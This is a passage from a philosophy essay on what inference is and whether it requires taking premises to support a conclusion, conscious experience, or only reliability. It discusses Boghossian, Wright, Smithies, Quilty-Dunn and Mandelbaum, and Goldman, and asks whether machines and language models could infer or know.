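Carroll doesn't state a conclusion, but philosophers usually conclude that a rule of inference is different from a premise. The small machine that applies *modus ponens* illustrates this. If an engineer deletes its rule and leaves R and R→W in its memory, it will never write W. Adding "if R and R→W, then W" as a third line doesn't change this, nor does adding a fourth or fifth. If the engineer restores the rule, the machine can write W from the original two lines.

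Rational insight therefore cannot just be belief in C. BonJour later described it as a direct grasp of how the conclusion follows from the premises, not acceptance of a further proposition. This avoids adding a premise, but it doesn't explain how grasping the connection leads someone to draw the conclusion.

### Boghossian's scale and his reason for excluding machines

In 2018 Boghossian placed human inferences on a scale according to how explicitly the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion. He numbered the scale after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1 thinking, which is quick and automatic, and System 2 thinking, which takes effort.

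| Level | What the thinker does |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | Considers a belief, asks what else it gives her reason to believe, takes a conclusion to follow, and knows which principle makes the step a good one |
| 1.75 | Does the same without knowing the principle |
| 1.5 | Reaches the conclusion at once, as in the rain example, without any explicit question or thought about support, though she is capable of both |
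| 1.25 | Reaches it in the same way, but may be too young to have such thoughts |

In his example of the lowest level, a boy called Jack is playing hide-and-seek and sees Jill's bicycle leaning against a tree. Jack thinks she wouldn't have left it there if she were hiding behind that tree, so she must be behind another one.

People also speak of inference in animals, computers and the unconscious processing behind human vision. To decide which cases belong together, Boghossian asks what matters when we judge how well people manage their beliefs. He picks out three features: the thinker makes the premises her reason for the conclusion (basing), her belief therefore rests on good or bad reasons (quality), and others can hold her responsible for reasoning well or badly (responsibility). Responsibility requires more than quality, because digestion can also be good or bad, but people aren't responsible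 for how well they digest, since they can't directly control it.

Boghossian thinks a transition without any taking would lack all three features. His example is a depressive who always follows the thought "I am having so much fun" with the thought "But there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but the man's enjoyment is not his reason for believing that people suffer. Boghossian thinks the man merely associates the two thoughts, since he doesn't take the first to support the second.

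The woman does not consciously think that her premises support her conclusion either, so Boghossian says that she tacitly takes them to support it. He compares this to unlocking a phone. People learn the steps explicitly and soon follow them without thinking, but they can recall them if something goes wrong. He also points out that she could always put "so" before her conclusion, and asks what this word could mean if she did not take her premises to justify the conclusion.

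Machines are not responsible for what they do. If a program reasons badly, people at most blame its designers, builders or users. Boghossian excludes animals too, because he doubts that they could have done otherwise in the way that control requires. He accepts that animals and machines may move from one representation to another because of what the representations are about, and that this may be all people mean when they say that animals and machines infer.

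This exclusion depends on how people now treat machines and on the notion of inference he chooses, which includes responsibility. He describes the relevant control as being able to reason differently if one thought it desirable, and it would take a further argument to show that no machine could ever have it. A system that reviewed its own steps and withdrew the bad ones would come closer to having it than the small machine does.

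### Getting into a taking and out again

Boghossian recognises that the taking condition faces regresses like Carroll's. The *ingress* regress concerns how someone comes to take her premises to support her conclusion. If she infers that they do, that inference requires another taking, which she would also have to infer, and so on. He answers that the most basic takings come from intuition. She has, without inference, a vivid impression that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true too.

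The *egress* regress concerns how the taking leads her to the conclusion. She accepts her premises and takes it that if they are true, the streets are wet. Moving from there to "the streets are wet" looks like another use of *modus ponens*, which would need its own taking. Boghossian replies with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This intention is conditional and rationally controls his strokes, yet he doesn't have to infer anything before swinging.

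Smithies disagrees, and argues that the player does make an inference. The player hits a backhand only because he also believes that the ball is coming to his left. That belief combines with his conditional intention to produce the intention to hit a backhand now, and this has exactly the form of an inference. He has no time to go through it consciously, but the belief and the intentions are his own, not those of some subsystem in his brain, and without the inference his stroke would not make sense as a rational response. Boghossian could deny that this is an inference because the player doesn't take anything to support anything, but that would assume the taking condition, which the example was meant to defend.

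Crispin Wright (2013), in *Comment on Paul Boghossian, "What is inference"*, argues that the problem arises whether the taking is general or specific. If it is general ("premises of this form support conclusions of that form"), the woman has to recognise that her thoughts about rain are a case of it, which is itself an inference. If it is specific to those thoughts, she needs a different taking for each of the countless inferences she can make, and she could get them all only by inferring them from something general. Unconscious processing does not help, because no finite part of a brain can complete an infinite series of steps either.

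Wright thinks the only solution is to allow that some state can guide a person's thinking without the person approving each move through a further taking. But if some moves in thinking must go unapproved, he sees no reason why ordinary inferences shouldn't be among them, so he drops the taking condition.

### Inferring as acting for a reason

In place of the taking condition, Wright proposes that someone infers a conclusion when she accepts the premises and comes to accept the conclusion for that reason. He compares this with the action of a woman who goes to the kitchen because she wants a beer and believes there is some in the fridge. Her belief and desire fully explain what she does and make it rational. She needn't also think that they give her a good reason, or accept a rule of doing what will satisfy her desires. Someone who was free to act on her supposed beliefs and desires but regularly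 failed to would not really have them. Wright suggests that following patterns like *modus ponens* is likewise part of what it is to have thoughts with "if" in them.

Wright admits that unsound inferences are a difficulty for his view. Many people reason: "If it rained, the streets are wet; it didn't rain; so the streets aren't wet." This fails when a water main has burst, so following the pattern can hardly be part of what it is to have such thoughts, and something else must make the step an inference. Wright also has no account of acting for one reason rather than another. His view removes the regress but does little to help explain inference in physical terms.

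### Children, dogs and overnight conclusions

Smithies argues that the taking condition would rule out much of what people ordinarily know. Suppose someone hears a forecast of rain, goes to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride, and wakes up knowing that the friend will, having reached this conclusion in her sleep. Boghossian has suggested that in such cases a person may just have an intuition, which her earlier beliefs caused but did not justify. Smithies replies that the sleeper knows the ride is off only because she already knew about the forecast and about her friend. If she had merely guessed at those things, she wouldn't know that the ride is off.

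Boghossian could say that she tacitly took the premises to support the conclusion while she slept. But he stopped the ingress regress by appealing to intuitions, which are conscious impressions that the premises support the conclusion. A tacit taking involves no such impression. It is at most a disposition to have one, and Smithies argues that this disposition cannot justify anything by itself.

His other cases are a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" and a dog who, in the same situation, fetches a ball to play with. Both seem to know who is there, and it is hard to see how they could know this without inferring it, but neither is likely to have a concept of support. Boghossian conjectures that children acquire this concept at three or four, when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality, but many toddlers can recognise a father's arrival before that.

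Smithies points out that toddlers act for reasons even though nobody holds them responsible for their actions. So we can't conclude that toddlers don't make inferences just because nobody blames them for their conclusions. The same reply applies to machines, although Smithies would still exclude them because he thinks a being without consciousness cannot reason.

### Whether taking explains anything

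Boghossian's opponents also deny that taking explains why the depressive isn't inferring. Smithies imagines that the man does take his enjoyment to support the conclusion that the world is full of suffering, and that this taking leads him to that conclusion by mere association. He now meets Boghossian's condition but still isn't inferring, because his thoughts lack the right kind of causal connection. Boghossian concedes that his condition does not specify what kind that is. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, add that once someone has described the right connection, the description will probably exclude the original depressive too, without any appeal to taking.

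McHugh and Way make a similar point about Fermat's Last Theorem. Boghossian says that nobody could infer the theorem directly from the Peano axioms because nobody could directly take the axioms to support it. But it is just as puzzling why nobody could take the axioms that way, and McHugh and Way think that whatever explains this may also explain why nobody could make the inference, without any appeal to takings.

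An argument for the condition that is harder to answer starts from the fact that nobody could sensibly say, "It rained, therefore the streets are wet, but that's a bad inference." The remark resembles G. E. Moore's example, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Ulf Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*, argues that any good account of inference has to explain why it is impossible, or at least seriously irrational, to infer something while judging the inference to be bad. The speaker seems to contradict herself, but an inference is something she does, and it is not obvious how an action could contradict a judgement.

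Hlobil thinks that this fact makes the taking condition attractive and that neither side has explained it. Boghossian treats rule-following as basic, so he has to assume that nobody can rationally follow a rule while believing it to be wrong. Wright has to assume that nobody can rationally act for a reason while believing it to be bad. Both assumptions are plausible, but each just restates the puzzle.

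McHugh and Way reply that the speaker is irrational simply because she violates her own standards. "The streets are wet, but I have no reason to believe it" is just as odd. It would be a mistake to explain this by saying that every belief comes with a second belief that one has a reason for it, since that would require infinitely many beliefs. They accept only the weaker condition that someone who infers is *committed* to her premises supporting her conclusion, whether or not she has any thought about that support.

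Hlobil (2019), in *Inferring by Attaching Force*, later argued that the taking is neither an intuition nor a belief. It cannot be an intuition, because it is often rational to go against one. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal, and it is not irrational to believe they are equal while one still looks longer.

Hlobil uses a story about two mathematicians to argue that seeing that a conclusion follows isn't a belief either. G. H. Hardy told Srinivasa Ramanujan that he had come in a cab with a dull number, 1729. Ramanujan replied that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways (1³ + 12³ and 9³ + 10³). Hlobil supposes that Ramanujan saw this in a single step. Hardy could have believed on Ramanujan's word that the conclusion followed, but that belief would not have let him take the same step. He would have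 needed what Ramanujan told him as an extra premise.

Hlobil's own view is that to infer is to commit oneself to a whole argument's being good, much as to judge something is to commit oneself to its truth. The taking and the inference are a single act, so no earlier taking needs justifying and the ingress regress never begins. This seems more plausible than the view that an intuition comes first and pushes the thinker towards the conclusion. But it makes it harder to say what a machine would lack. A program that withdrew a conclusion whenever someone showed it that the step was bad would behave as if it had this commitment. Hlobil says that a reasoner who is conscious of both her inference and her doubt about it must feel a tension between them. Whether a system that felt nothing could have the commitment is a question about consciousness.

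### Inference as a rule built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give an account of inference that doesn't involve seeing that the conclusion follows. They start from quick, unconscious cases. In one, someone is so absorbed in a book that she doesn't notice her apartment door open and close, and a moment later she finds herself believing that her roommate is home. Her landlord is the one who usually comes in, so mere association would have suggested him. But she knows that he is abroad, and she seems to have used this information without noticing.

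They call the basic kind of inference a *bare inferential transition*. A step from one mental state to another is of this kind if it meets three conditions:

1. Both states have parts arranged in a definite structure, as sentences do.
2. A rule built into the system's architecture links them because of that structure.
3. Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" has such a structure, since there is a right way to divide it into meaningful parts, and "nas a" is not one of those parts. Any piece of a picture of a banana shows part of the scene, so the picture has no such structure. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest an example of a rule that depends on structure. The rule leads from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and it works the same way for any other adjective and noun.

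A rule is built into a system if, other things being equal, the system produces a state that fits the second half of the rule whenever it has states that fit the first half. Nothing in the system has to represent the rule, so the Tortoise has no further premise to demand. Only something below the level of thoughts, such as limited memory or an injury, can stop the rule from operating. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine that a blow to the head makes someone go from the premises of a *modus ponens* argument to "Bob Dylan is Jesus". They count this as a malfunction, not as evidence that her mind followed a strange rule all along. A mind could even have *modus ponens* built in and usually fail to apply it, if something kept interfering.

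On this account, no rule about form alone permits the step from "apples are red" to "apples are coloured", because the same rule would also permit the step from "apples are red" to "apples are square". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that the thinker must either use the further thought "if something is red, it is coloured" or be making a mere association. They predict that if she does not use the further thought, the link will weaken as associations do.

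Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also allow for something like taking. Suppose a logician has decided that *modus ponens* is invalid, although her mind still has the rule built in. She keeps making the transition but rejects it when she thinks about it. Most people, unlike her, are disposed to think "it rained, *therefore* the streets are wet", and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum call a transition with this extra disposition *rich*. A transition doesn't have to be conscious, whether or not it is rich.

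### Which machines would pass

The small machine that applies *modus ponens* meets all three conditions if its symbol strings count as representations, which Searle would deny. So does the kernel of a proof checker that builds each new theorem from earlier ones. A moisture sensor fails because its states lack the right sort of parts. The system hard-wired to go from rain to wet streets fails because its rule applies to only one subject. None of these machines makes rich transitions, since none can form a thought with "therefore" in it.

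A harder case is a machine with an enormous table that lists the right conclusion for every pair of premises it could receive. It would give the same answers as the small machine, including to questions that nobody happened to ask. But no single rule about structure produces the entries, and changing one would leave the others as they were. The machine with the table therefore seems to fail the second condition, although it is just as reliable.

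A language model may or may not satisfy this account. Its text has grammatical structure, but the account concerns the internal states that produce the text, and experiments would have to show whether those states have parts that a general rule could operate on. Mistakes alone would not rule the model out, since it might have a rule and sometimes fail to apply it.

By Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's standard, a machine can infer and still be thoroughly unreliable. The machine with the reversed rule, "from Y and X→Y, write X", counts as inferring just as much as the one with *modus ponens*. They accept this kind of result because they leave open whether a mind's built-in logic is a good one. Even their rule about brown cows leads from "this is a toy duck" to "this is a duck".

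### Whether people take some steps blindly

Carroll's regress shows that nobody could complete an inference if they first had to conclude that each step was permitted, so a person must take some steps without doing this. Even if Boghossian's appeal to intuition works, she still has to go from the intuition to the conclusion without first approving that step. People take some steps blindly in this sense, so it is no objection to a machine that it does too.

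People can still sometimes see that a conclusion follows. The woman may see it as she draws the conclusion, as Hlobil's view allows, or she may check afterwards. A person can also check *modus ponens* against its truth table, which the small machine can't do, but that check uses *modus ponens*, so she can't have checked every pattern of reasoning before using any of them.

The taking condition has almost nothing to do with reliability. The man who infers from wet streets that it rained may fully meet the condition and still be wrong. The small machine never goes from truths to a falsehood, even though it takes nothing to support anything. Boghossian can accept this. Smithies reports that one of Boghossian's options for the overnight case is to say that the sleeper has a reliable belief but not knowledge, which assumes that a belief can be reliable without any taking.

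Taking could still make a person more reliable in practice. Someone who asks herself whether wet streets show that it rained may think of a burst water main. This benefit comes from her ability to question a step and change her mind, and it depends on how well she judges whether the premises support the conclusion. If she judges this poorly, she will reject sound inferences as well as bad ones.

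## The view that only conscious beings can reason

Smithies accepts that toddlers and dogs can infer without taking their premises to support a conclusion. But in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), he argues that a zombie, which feels nothing, would not reason or know anything about the world. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, his summary of one chapter of the book, he says that a zombie would at best have "z-liefs". These would guide its behaviour as beliefs guide ours, but it would make no sense to call them rational or irrational.

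Unlike Lewis, Smithies does not argue that physical things cannot reason. He assumes only that people can coherently imagine a zombie, not that one could exist, and he takes no side on whether experience is physical. His earlier paper *The Mental Lives of Zombies* (2012) discusses Block's example of Commander Data, an android whose mental states have the same causes and effects as a person's but whose brain is made of silicon. Block thinks that we have no idea how to find out whether Data is conscious, but that Data has beliefs either way. Smithies thinks that whether Data has beliefs depends on whether he is conscious.

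### What a zombie would have instead of beliefs

Searle held that a creature that could never be conscious would have no states that are about anything. Smithies disagrees, partly because of experiments on vision. In the Titchener illusion, people misjudge the size of a coin by eye but open their fingers by the right amount when they reach for it. According to one influential explanation, one visual pathway produces the mistaken experience, while a second, unconscious pathway represents the coin's size accurately and guides the hand without affecting how the coin looks. If some states can represent the world without any link to experience, a zombie's states could do so too, and this argument doesn't rule out that a computer's states could as well.

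Smithies denies that zombies can be rational. He starts from a contrast between beliefs and what philosophers call *subdoxastic* states, which are below the level of belief. According to Noam Chomsky, people understand sentences because their minds store rules of grammar and apply them in steps that resemble a deduction. A linguist who believed both one of these rules and its denial would be irrational, but she is not irrational if she sincerely rejects a rule that her own mind still uses. Similarly, the visual system computes the shapes of objects from the light reaching the two eyes, and nobody judges this process reasonable or unreasonable.

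Smithies thinks some further difference must explain why standards of rationality apply to beliefs and not to these other states. His explanation is that to believe something is to be disposed to judge it consciously when the question comes up. In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, he later described believing something as feeling convinced of it, or being disposed to feel convinced. A stored rule of grammar may also affect experience, since it helps a person understand what she hears. But it is a rule of grammar because of its part in processing language, not because of any conscious judgement it produces.

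For Smithies, this dispute is about more than the word "belief". Chalmers has suggested that if we removed consciousness from the concept of belief, the "pseudobelief" that remained would explain nearly everything that belief explains. Smithies is happy to let people use the word either way, but he claims that pseudobeliefs, unlike beliefs, could not give someone a reason to believe something else.

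### The Chomsky cases

The philosopher Stephen Stich had explained the contrast partly by how states combine. Beliefs combine freely to produce new beliefs, while rules of grammar work only within a specialised system. Suppose someone's language system uses a certain rule *r*, and she believes that if *r* is correct, Chomsky is mistaken. She will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken unless she also believes that *r* is correct. If free combination were all that belief required, a machine could have beliefs without feeling anything.

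Smithies tests this idea with two variations on the example:

| | Would she consciously judge that *r* is correct? | Does *r* combine with her other beliefs? | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | Yes | No | Does not infer that Chomsky is mistaken |
| **Case 2** | No | Yes | Infers that Chomsky is mistaken |

She seems irrational in both cases. In Case 1 she is committed to the conclusion but fails to draw it. Smithies infers that she believes *r*, although *r* doesn't combine with her other beliefs. In Case 2 she draws a conclusion that isn't supported by anything she would accept. He infers that she doesn't believe *r*, although *r* combines with her beliefs just as another belief would. So he thinks access to consciousness determines whether she believes *r*.

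In *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, Malmgren objects that the cases leave out too much. In Case 1, an injury might be preventing an inference the woman would otherwise make. Then *r* still has the normal tendency to combine with her beliefs, and the case does not separate the two properties. Or her mind might be built so that *r* never combines with anything. Malmgren doubts that rationality would then require the woman to do something she could not do without substantially rebuilding her mind.

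Case 2 has another weakness as an argument about machines. The woman who lacks a conscious judgement that *r* is correct would also not assert *r*, defend it or reconsider it when given evidence against it. Her zombie twin, by contrast, would readily state and argue for ordinary z-liefs. The case may therefore show that a reasoner must be able to review her premises, but not that the review has to involve experience.

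### Blindsight and super-blindsight

Smithies relies on blindsight to argue that experience itself matters. In *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, he compares a blindsight patient to someone who wakes from an operation without knowing that a neuroscientist has implanted a device in her brain that registers objects outside her field of vision. A doctor holds up some fingers behind her head and asks how many there are. She guesses correctly, but Smithies thinks she does not know the answer, because she has no reason to think one number more likely than another.

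His argument about actual patients has three premises:

1. Patients do not normally form beliefs about what is in the blind part of the visual field until they learn that their guesses are reliable.
2. They are being perfectly reasonable, since the damage has affected their sight and not their reasoning.
3. If the unconscious information justified a belief, it would be less than fully reasonable to withhold that belief.

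Smithies concludes that the information doesn't justify a belief. Patients can still gain knowledge by inference from their track record. A patient might reason: "I'm inclined to guess that there's an X; guesses like this are usually right; so there's probably an X." The patient knows the first premise by introspection, and the second from past results or because an experimenter told him. Smithies says that the unconscious perception doesn't justify this conclusion, although it produced the guess.

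The third premise is open to doubt. Jacob Berger's review of the book, *Consciousness and its place in epistemology*, suggests that a blindsight patient may be blamelessly irrational, because he has evidence that he cannot consciously take into account. Smithies would reply that this treats a problem with vision as a problem with reasoning. But as Block pointed out, blindsight takes away access as well as experience. The lack of access alone could explain why it is reasonable for the patient to suspend judgement.

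Block's imaginary *super-blindsighter* has information that is access conscious but not phenomenally conscious. Without any prompting, he finds himself believing that there is an X on his blind side, and he uses this belief in reasoning and action. Smithies thinks the super-blindsighter's belief is still unjustified, because the only changes from ordinary blindsight are that he forms reliable beliefs automatically and feels confident about them. Confidence can be unjustified, and Smithies doesn't think reliability is enough to justify a belief either.

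In *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*, Smithies describes a *hyper-blindsighter*, who forms reliable beliefs about what is in front of him and also, without inference or observation, about his own unconscious perceptions. Smithies thinks the beliefs about his perceptions are unjustified too, so they cannot justify his beliefs about what is in front of him.

### Abominable conjunctions

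To support these judgements, Smithies argues that whatever justifies a belief must also let the believer tell that she has a justification. Someone who sees an X can notice that there seems to be one, and can work out by reflection that this is a good reason to believe there is, as long as nothing counts against it. The super-blindsighter has no such experience to notice. If his unconscious information could still justify a belief, he could be justified in believing "There's an X on my blind side, and I have no justification for believing that there is."

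Smithies calls such claims *abominable conjunctions* and thinks nobody could be justified in believing one. He compares holding such a belief to having another drink while believing you shouldn't. In the discussion below the article, Eric Thomson suggested that the patient could more modestly think, "There's an X, but I don't know whether I'm justified in thinking so." Smithies replied that this is unstable too, since it is irrational to keep a belief while having no view on whether it is justified.

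Smithies makes a similar argument about reasoning. He holds that, roughly, a belief is rational if it would survive ideal critical reflection. Someone who reflects can consider only what introspection makes available, which Smithies thinks is limited to conscious states and states defined by their relation to conscious ones. He concludes that no other state can help make a belief rational.

The last step matters most for machines. A program could keep an accurate record of its premises, check how well they support its conclusion and withdraw the conclusion if the support failed. Such a program would never print an abominable conjunction. Smithies would have to say that this is not introspection, because the program feels nothing. But the conjunctions show only that a reasoner needs some access to its grounds.

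### A requirement on the reasoner

Smithies does not think that every step in reasoning has to be conscious. Someone who sees wet streets and infers that it rained relies on many background beliefs, for example about how often water mains burst. Smithies points out in his paper against the taking condition that attention limits how much anyone can think about at once, so much of what supports a conclusion has to stay in the background. He also allows inferences in which nothing is conscious, such as the overnight conclusion about the bike ride.

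In such cases, the reasoner must have beliefs whose contents could appear in conscious judgements, even if they do not appear while she draws the conclusion. If she wakes up and wonders how she knows about the bike ride, she can recall the forecast and what she knows about her friend.

This leaves very little difference between the woman and a zombie. Suppose she and her zombie twin reach the same conclusion overnight, through identical brain processes and without feeling anything. According to Smithies, only the woman has made an inference, because only she could later have the corresponding conscious thoughts. Someone might object that an experience that never happens can hardly make a difference to a step that has already happened. Smithies can answer that her states are beliefs because she could consciously reflect on them, and that inference is a relation between beliefs. But this answer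 relies on his theory of belief, so the example doesn't independently support that theory.

### Whether access would be enough

Smithies rejects the view that access consciousness is what allows a state to justify beliefs. He uses super-blindsight to show that access isn't sufficient, and unattended experience to suggest that it isn't necessary. A woman absorbed in a book may hear rain against the window without attending to it. Smithies thinks the sound may still give her a reason to believe it is raining, even if she can't use that reason until she attends to the sound. This assumes that she experiences the sound before she notices it, which some theories of consciousness deny.

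Howell, in his review of *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness*, thinks zombies are more capable than the argument about super-blindsight suggests. Even a hyper-blindsighter lacks many of the functions of normal vision, whereas a zombie has states that play all the same roles as ordinary visual experiences and would say that the room looks a certain way.

Howell applies this to what Smithies calls *presentational force*, the way perceiving something, unlike merely imagining it, seems to put a person in touch with the thing itself. A zombie would also treat perceiving and imagining differently, so it would have a functional equivalent of this force. Howell asks why this equivalent could not justify the zombie's beliefs. The justification would not have to come from reliability. The zombie could have its own ban on abominable conjunctions and its own way of telling what its evidence supports.

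Smithies could reply that a perfect imitation of justification is still an imitation. But the blindsight cases no longer help him show this, because the patients and their imaginary counterparts lack functions as well as experience. Howell admits that he too feels he would be "flying epistemically blind" without consciousness, but he distrusts this intuition because people who try to imagine losing their experience tend to imagine losing what it does for them as well. On this point, the case for access is at least as good as the case for experience. But access still has to be of the right kind. The small machine can use the sentence "it rained" in applying its rule, but it cannot check whether the sentence is well supported.

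### Unconscious perception as a reason

In *Unconscious Perceptual Justification*, Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn (2018) argue that some actual unconscious perceptions justify beliefs. Their main example is P.S., a patient whose brain damage left her with no conscious experience of the left side of things. Experimenters showed her two pictures of a house, one with flames coming from its left side. When they asked which house she would prefer to live in, she thought the question was silly because the houses looked the same to her. Yet when she had to choose, she picked the house without flames about 75 to 80 per cent of the time.

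Berger and his colleagues think that P.S. unconsciously saw the flames, came to believe that the house was on fire and chose sensibly on that basis. If she had picked the burning house 80 per cent of the time, her choices would have seemed less reasonable. They admit that some researchers doubt whether such perception is unconscious, since a patient may see something faintly and be reluctant to report it. Her choices also do not show that she believed there was a fire, since some less specific response to the picture could have made her avoid it.

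They also present a dilemma for anyone who thinks that only conscious perception can justify beliefs. If consciousness is more than a matter of what a state does, it is mysterious why it should enable a state to justify beliefs. If it is only a matter of what a state does, the leading theories do not explain why that role is necessary for justification. On global workspace theory, for example, a state is conscious when it is available to many systems in the brain. This helps it influence more beliefs but doesn't make it better evidence. A vain person's belief in his own brilliance may affect everything he does and still be unjustified.

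Smithies accepts the first option in part, since he regards the link between consciousness and rationality as fundamental. Every theory has to leave something unexplained, so this doesn't refute his view. But it means that he has to justify the link by showing that it makes sense of particular cases, and his critics dispute his judgements about those cases.

### Rational zombies

Smithies believes in unconscious representation because psychologists cannot explain behaviour without it. Raleigh, in *Comments on Smithies*, replies that the same reasoning supports calling zombies rational. In a zombie world, some lawyers would make better arguments than others, and some scientists would make better use of their evidence. Economists could predict what zombies would buy using rational choice theory. Raleigh argues that anyone who says zombies have only an imitation of rationality should also say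 they have only an imitation of representation.

In a passage Howell quotes, Smithies answers that we can explain a zombie's behaviour but cannot show that it is rational in the light of the zombie's own reasons. This answer could work for the economic example, since biologists also use game theory to explain the behaviour of creatures they would not call rational. It is harder to apply to the scientists, because to explain why one zombie's predictions succeed more often than another's, we would have to mention that she checks her instruments, considers other explanations and gives up theories that fail. The same habits make a human scientist rational, and Smithies needs to explain why they would not count as the zombie's own reasons.

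Raleigh also raises a problem about how anyone could know her own experience. If a zombie could exist, the same physical causes would make both it and its human twin say "I'm in pain." The pain itself would seem to play no part in causing the twin's belief that she is in pain, and it is hard to see how the pain could be her reason for that belief. Smithies avoids part of this problem by assuming only that zombies are conceivable. But the problem remains for anyone who thinks that zombies are really possible and that a reason must help cause the belief it supports.

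### What could survive in a zombie world

In *Phenomenal Grounds of Epistemic Value*, Kriegel asks which of the things that make a mind good at knowing would remain without experience. He considers justification, true belief, acquaintance and understanding.

Kriegel suggests a compromise on justification that captures much of what each side wants to say. A reliable blindsighter who knows nothing about his own reliability has *third-person* justification, because an informed observer can see that his beliefs are well founded. He lacks *first-person* justification, because he has no idea why he should hold them. But Howell's objection applies again, since a zombie that could explain and defend its beliefs would be much less like the blindsighter.

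Kriegel has more sympathy for an argument about true belief. He doubts that a person has a definite number of unconscious beliefs, because interpreters could divide the same unconscious states in many equally good ways. Conscious judgements seem to be separate events that happen whether or not anyone interprets them. If that is right, a zombie might have no definite beliefs to be true or false. The argument is less convincing for a program that stores its premises as separate sentences, since anyone can count them, though counting them does not settle whether they mean anything to the program.

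He also favours the view that only a conscious being can be directly *acquainted* with something, as a person is with the taste of a mango. A zombie could learn every fact about the taste and still lack this acquaintance. Understanding may also require conscious experience. Many people know that the sun is about 1.3 million times bigger than the earth, but they grasp the difference better when they see a basketball beside an apple seed. The philosopher David Bourget argues that this grasp is a conscious experience. If seeing that a conclusion follows is the same kind of experience, a zombie could not have rational insight in the full sense. But people who have not seen the basketball can still have a true and justified belief about the sun's size, so a being without this experience could still have some knowledge.

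*Can AI Know?* (2024) argues more directly that knowledge does not require experience. On the traditional analysis, knowledge is true, justified belief that is not true merely by luck. Suppose the woman mistakes a sprinkler for rain and concludes that the streets are wet. They are, but only because a water main has burst. Her belief is true and may be justified, but it is true by luck, so she does not know that the streets are wet. The paper argues that nothing in this analysis requires experience. Anyone who accepts it therefore has to accept that AI systems might know things, and anyone who thinks knowledge requires experience has to change the analysis.

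Smithies could accept the whole analysis and still deny that a zombie knows anything, because he thinks the words "belief" and "justified" already imply consciousness. The argument does challenge people who define those words by what a state does or how reliably it arises, but still assume that a machine couldn't know anything because it feels nothing.

### Accurate conclusions that nobody feels

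Suppose a computer that feels nothing outputs only conclusions that follow from its premises. On Smithies's view, it may represent the rain and the streets, but it doesn't infer, and it doesn't know that the streets are wet. His argument gives no reason to expect it to make mistakes. The woman's zombie twin, by definition, gives the same answers as she does, so the two are equally accurate in the same surroundings.

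People could also gain knowledge from the computer, much as a blindsight patient can from his guesses. A user who knows that its answers have nearly always been right can infer that the next one probably is too. For the small machine, she has a better basis, which is the proof that its rule preserves truth. If the computer kept a record of its own successes and adjusted its conclusions to fit, it would become more reliable, but Smithies would say that it was only adding more z-liefs.

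If Smithies's view is correct, tests of a machine's performance cannot settle whether it reasons, because it would also have to be conscious. Consciousness alone would not be enough, since the machine's experiences might have nothing to do with its proofs. Smithies discusses an example in which a person's stored rules of grammar cause her to feel itches and tickles. This does not make her believe the rules, because an itch is not a judgement that a rule is correct. On his view, a machine would believe its premises only if it were disposed to judge them consciously.

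## The view that reliability is enough

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually leads to true beliefs, even if the believer has no idea what that process was. BonJour, Boghossian and Smithies instead hold that whatever justifies a conclusion must be something the reasoner can appreciate, whether by seeing that the conclusion follows, by taking it to follow or by reflecting on conscious reasons.

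### Goldman's theory

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, gave reliabilism its standard form. He wanted to explain justification without using any term that already implies it. He therefore ruled out terms such as "has good grounds", "sees that" and "apprehends that", but allowed terms such as "believes", "true" and "causes". By this standard, saying that the woman's conclusion is justified because she sees that it follows does not explain what makes it justified.

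He first argued that a belief can be certain to be true and still be unjustified. In one example, a fraudulent logic teacher tells a man called Humperdink that any statement made up of at least forty alternatives joined by "or" is very probably true. Humperdink believes one such statement for that reason. He hasn't noticed that its seventh alternative is "I exist", which makes the statement true whenever anyone believes it. His belief is unjustified because he based it on the teacher's rule.

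Goldman concluded that justification depends on how a belief is caused. People regard beliefs from perception, memory and good reasoning, which are mostly true, as justified, and beliefs from wishful thinking and guesswork, which are often false, as unjustified. Justification also increases with reliability. Someone who saw a mountain goat from 30 yards away is less likely to be mistaken than someone who glimpsed it in the distance, and has a better justified belief.

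Inference needs separate treatment, because even perfect reasoning can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman calls a process *conditionally reliable* if a large enough share of its conclusions are true when its inputs are true. His theory then has two main rules:

1. A belief is justified if it comes directly from a reliable process that does not start from other beliefs, as seeing and hearing do not.
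2. A belief is justified if it comes from a conditionally reliable process that starts from other beliefs, as inference does, and those beliefs are themselves justified.

If the woman heard the rain, the first rule justifies her belief that it rained. *Modus ponens* never leads from truths to a falsehood, so if she is also justified in believing that rain wets the streets, the second rule justifies her conclusion. If she believed it rained because of her horoscope, the same inference would not justify her conclusion. On this theory, a belief's history matters more than what the believer can now say in its defence. Someone who has forgotten the excellent evidence they once had for a belief may still be justified in holding it.

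Goldman mentions a weakness of the second rule in a note. If each of twenty steps in a chain of reasoning has a 95 per cent chance of leading from truth to truth, independently of the others, the chance that they all do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Yet under the rule, the final conclusion is justified as long as 95 per cent is enough for each step. Goldman replies that he is describing people's ordinary idea of justification, which they formed without thinking of such cases, and that someone who wanted a better idea could strengthen the rule. The problem does not arise for a chain of steps by *modus ponens*.

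BonJour thought the woman needed a reason to accept that her conclusion is true if her premises are. Goldman's rule requires only that the process she uses be conditionally reliable. She doesn't have to believe that it is, so she doesn't need the kind of extra premise the Tortoise kept demanding from Achilles.

Goldman allows that people sometimes see that something is true by thought alone. He describes seeing a simple logical truth as a very fast mental process that nobody can divide into parts by introspection, and compares it with the calculations of people who can solve difficult sums but can't report how they do it. On his theory, such insight justifies a belief because it is reliable. BonJour holds that an insight justifies a belief because it gives the thinker a reason, and that even a mistaken insight can do so. They would therefore disagree about a person whose apparent insights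 were vivid but usually wrong.

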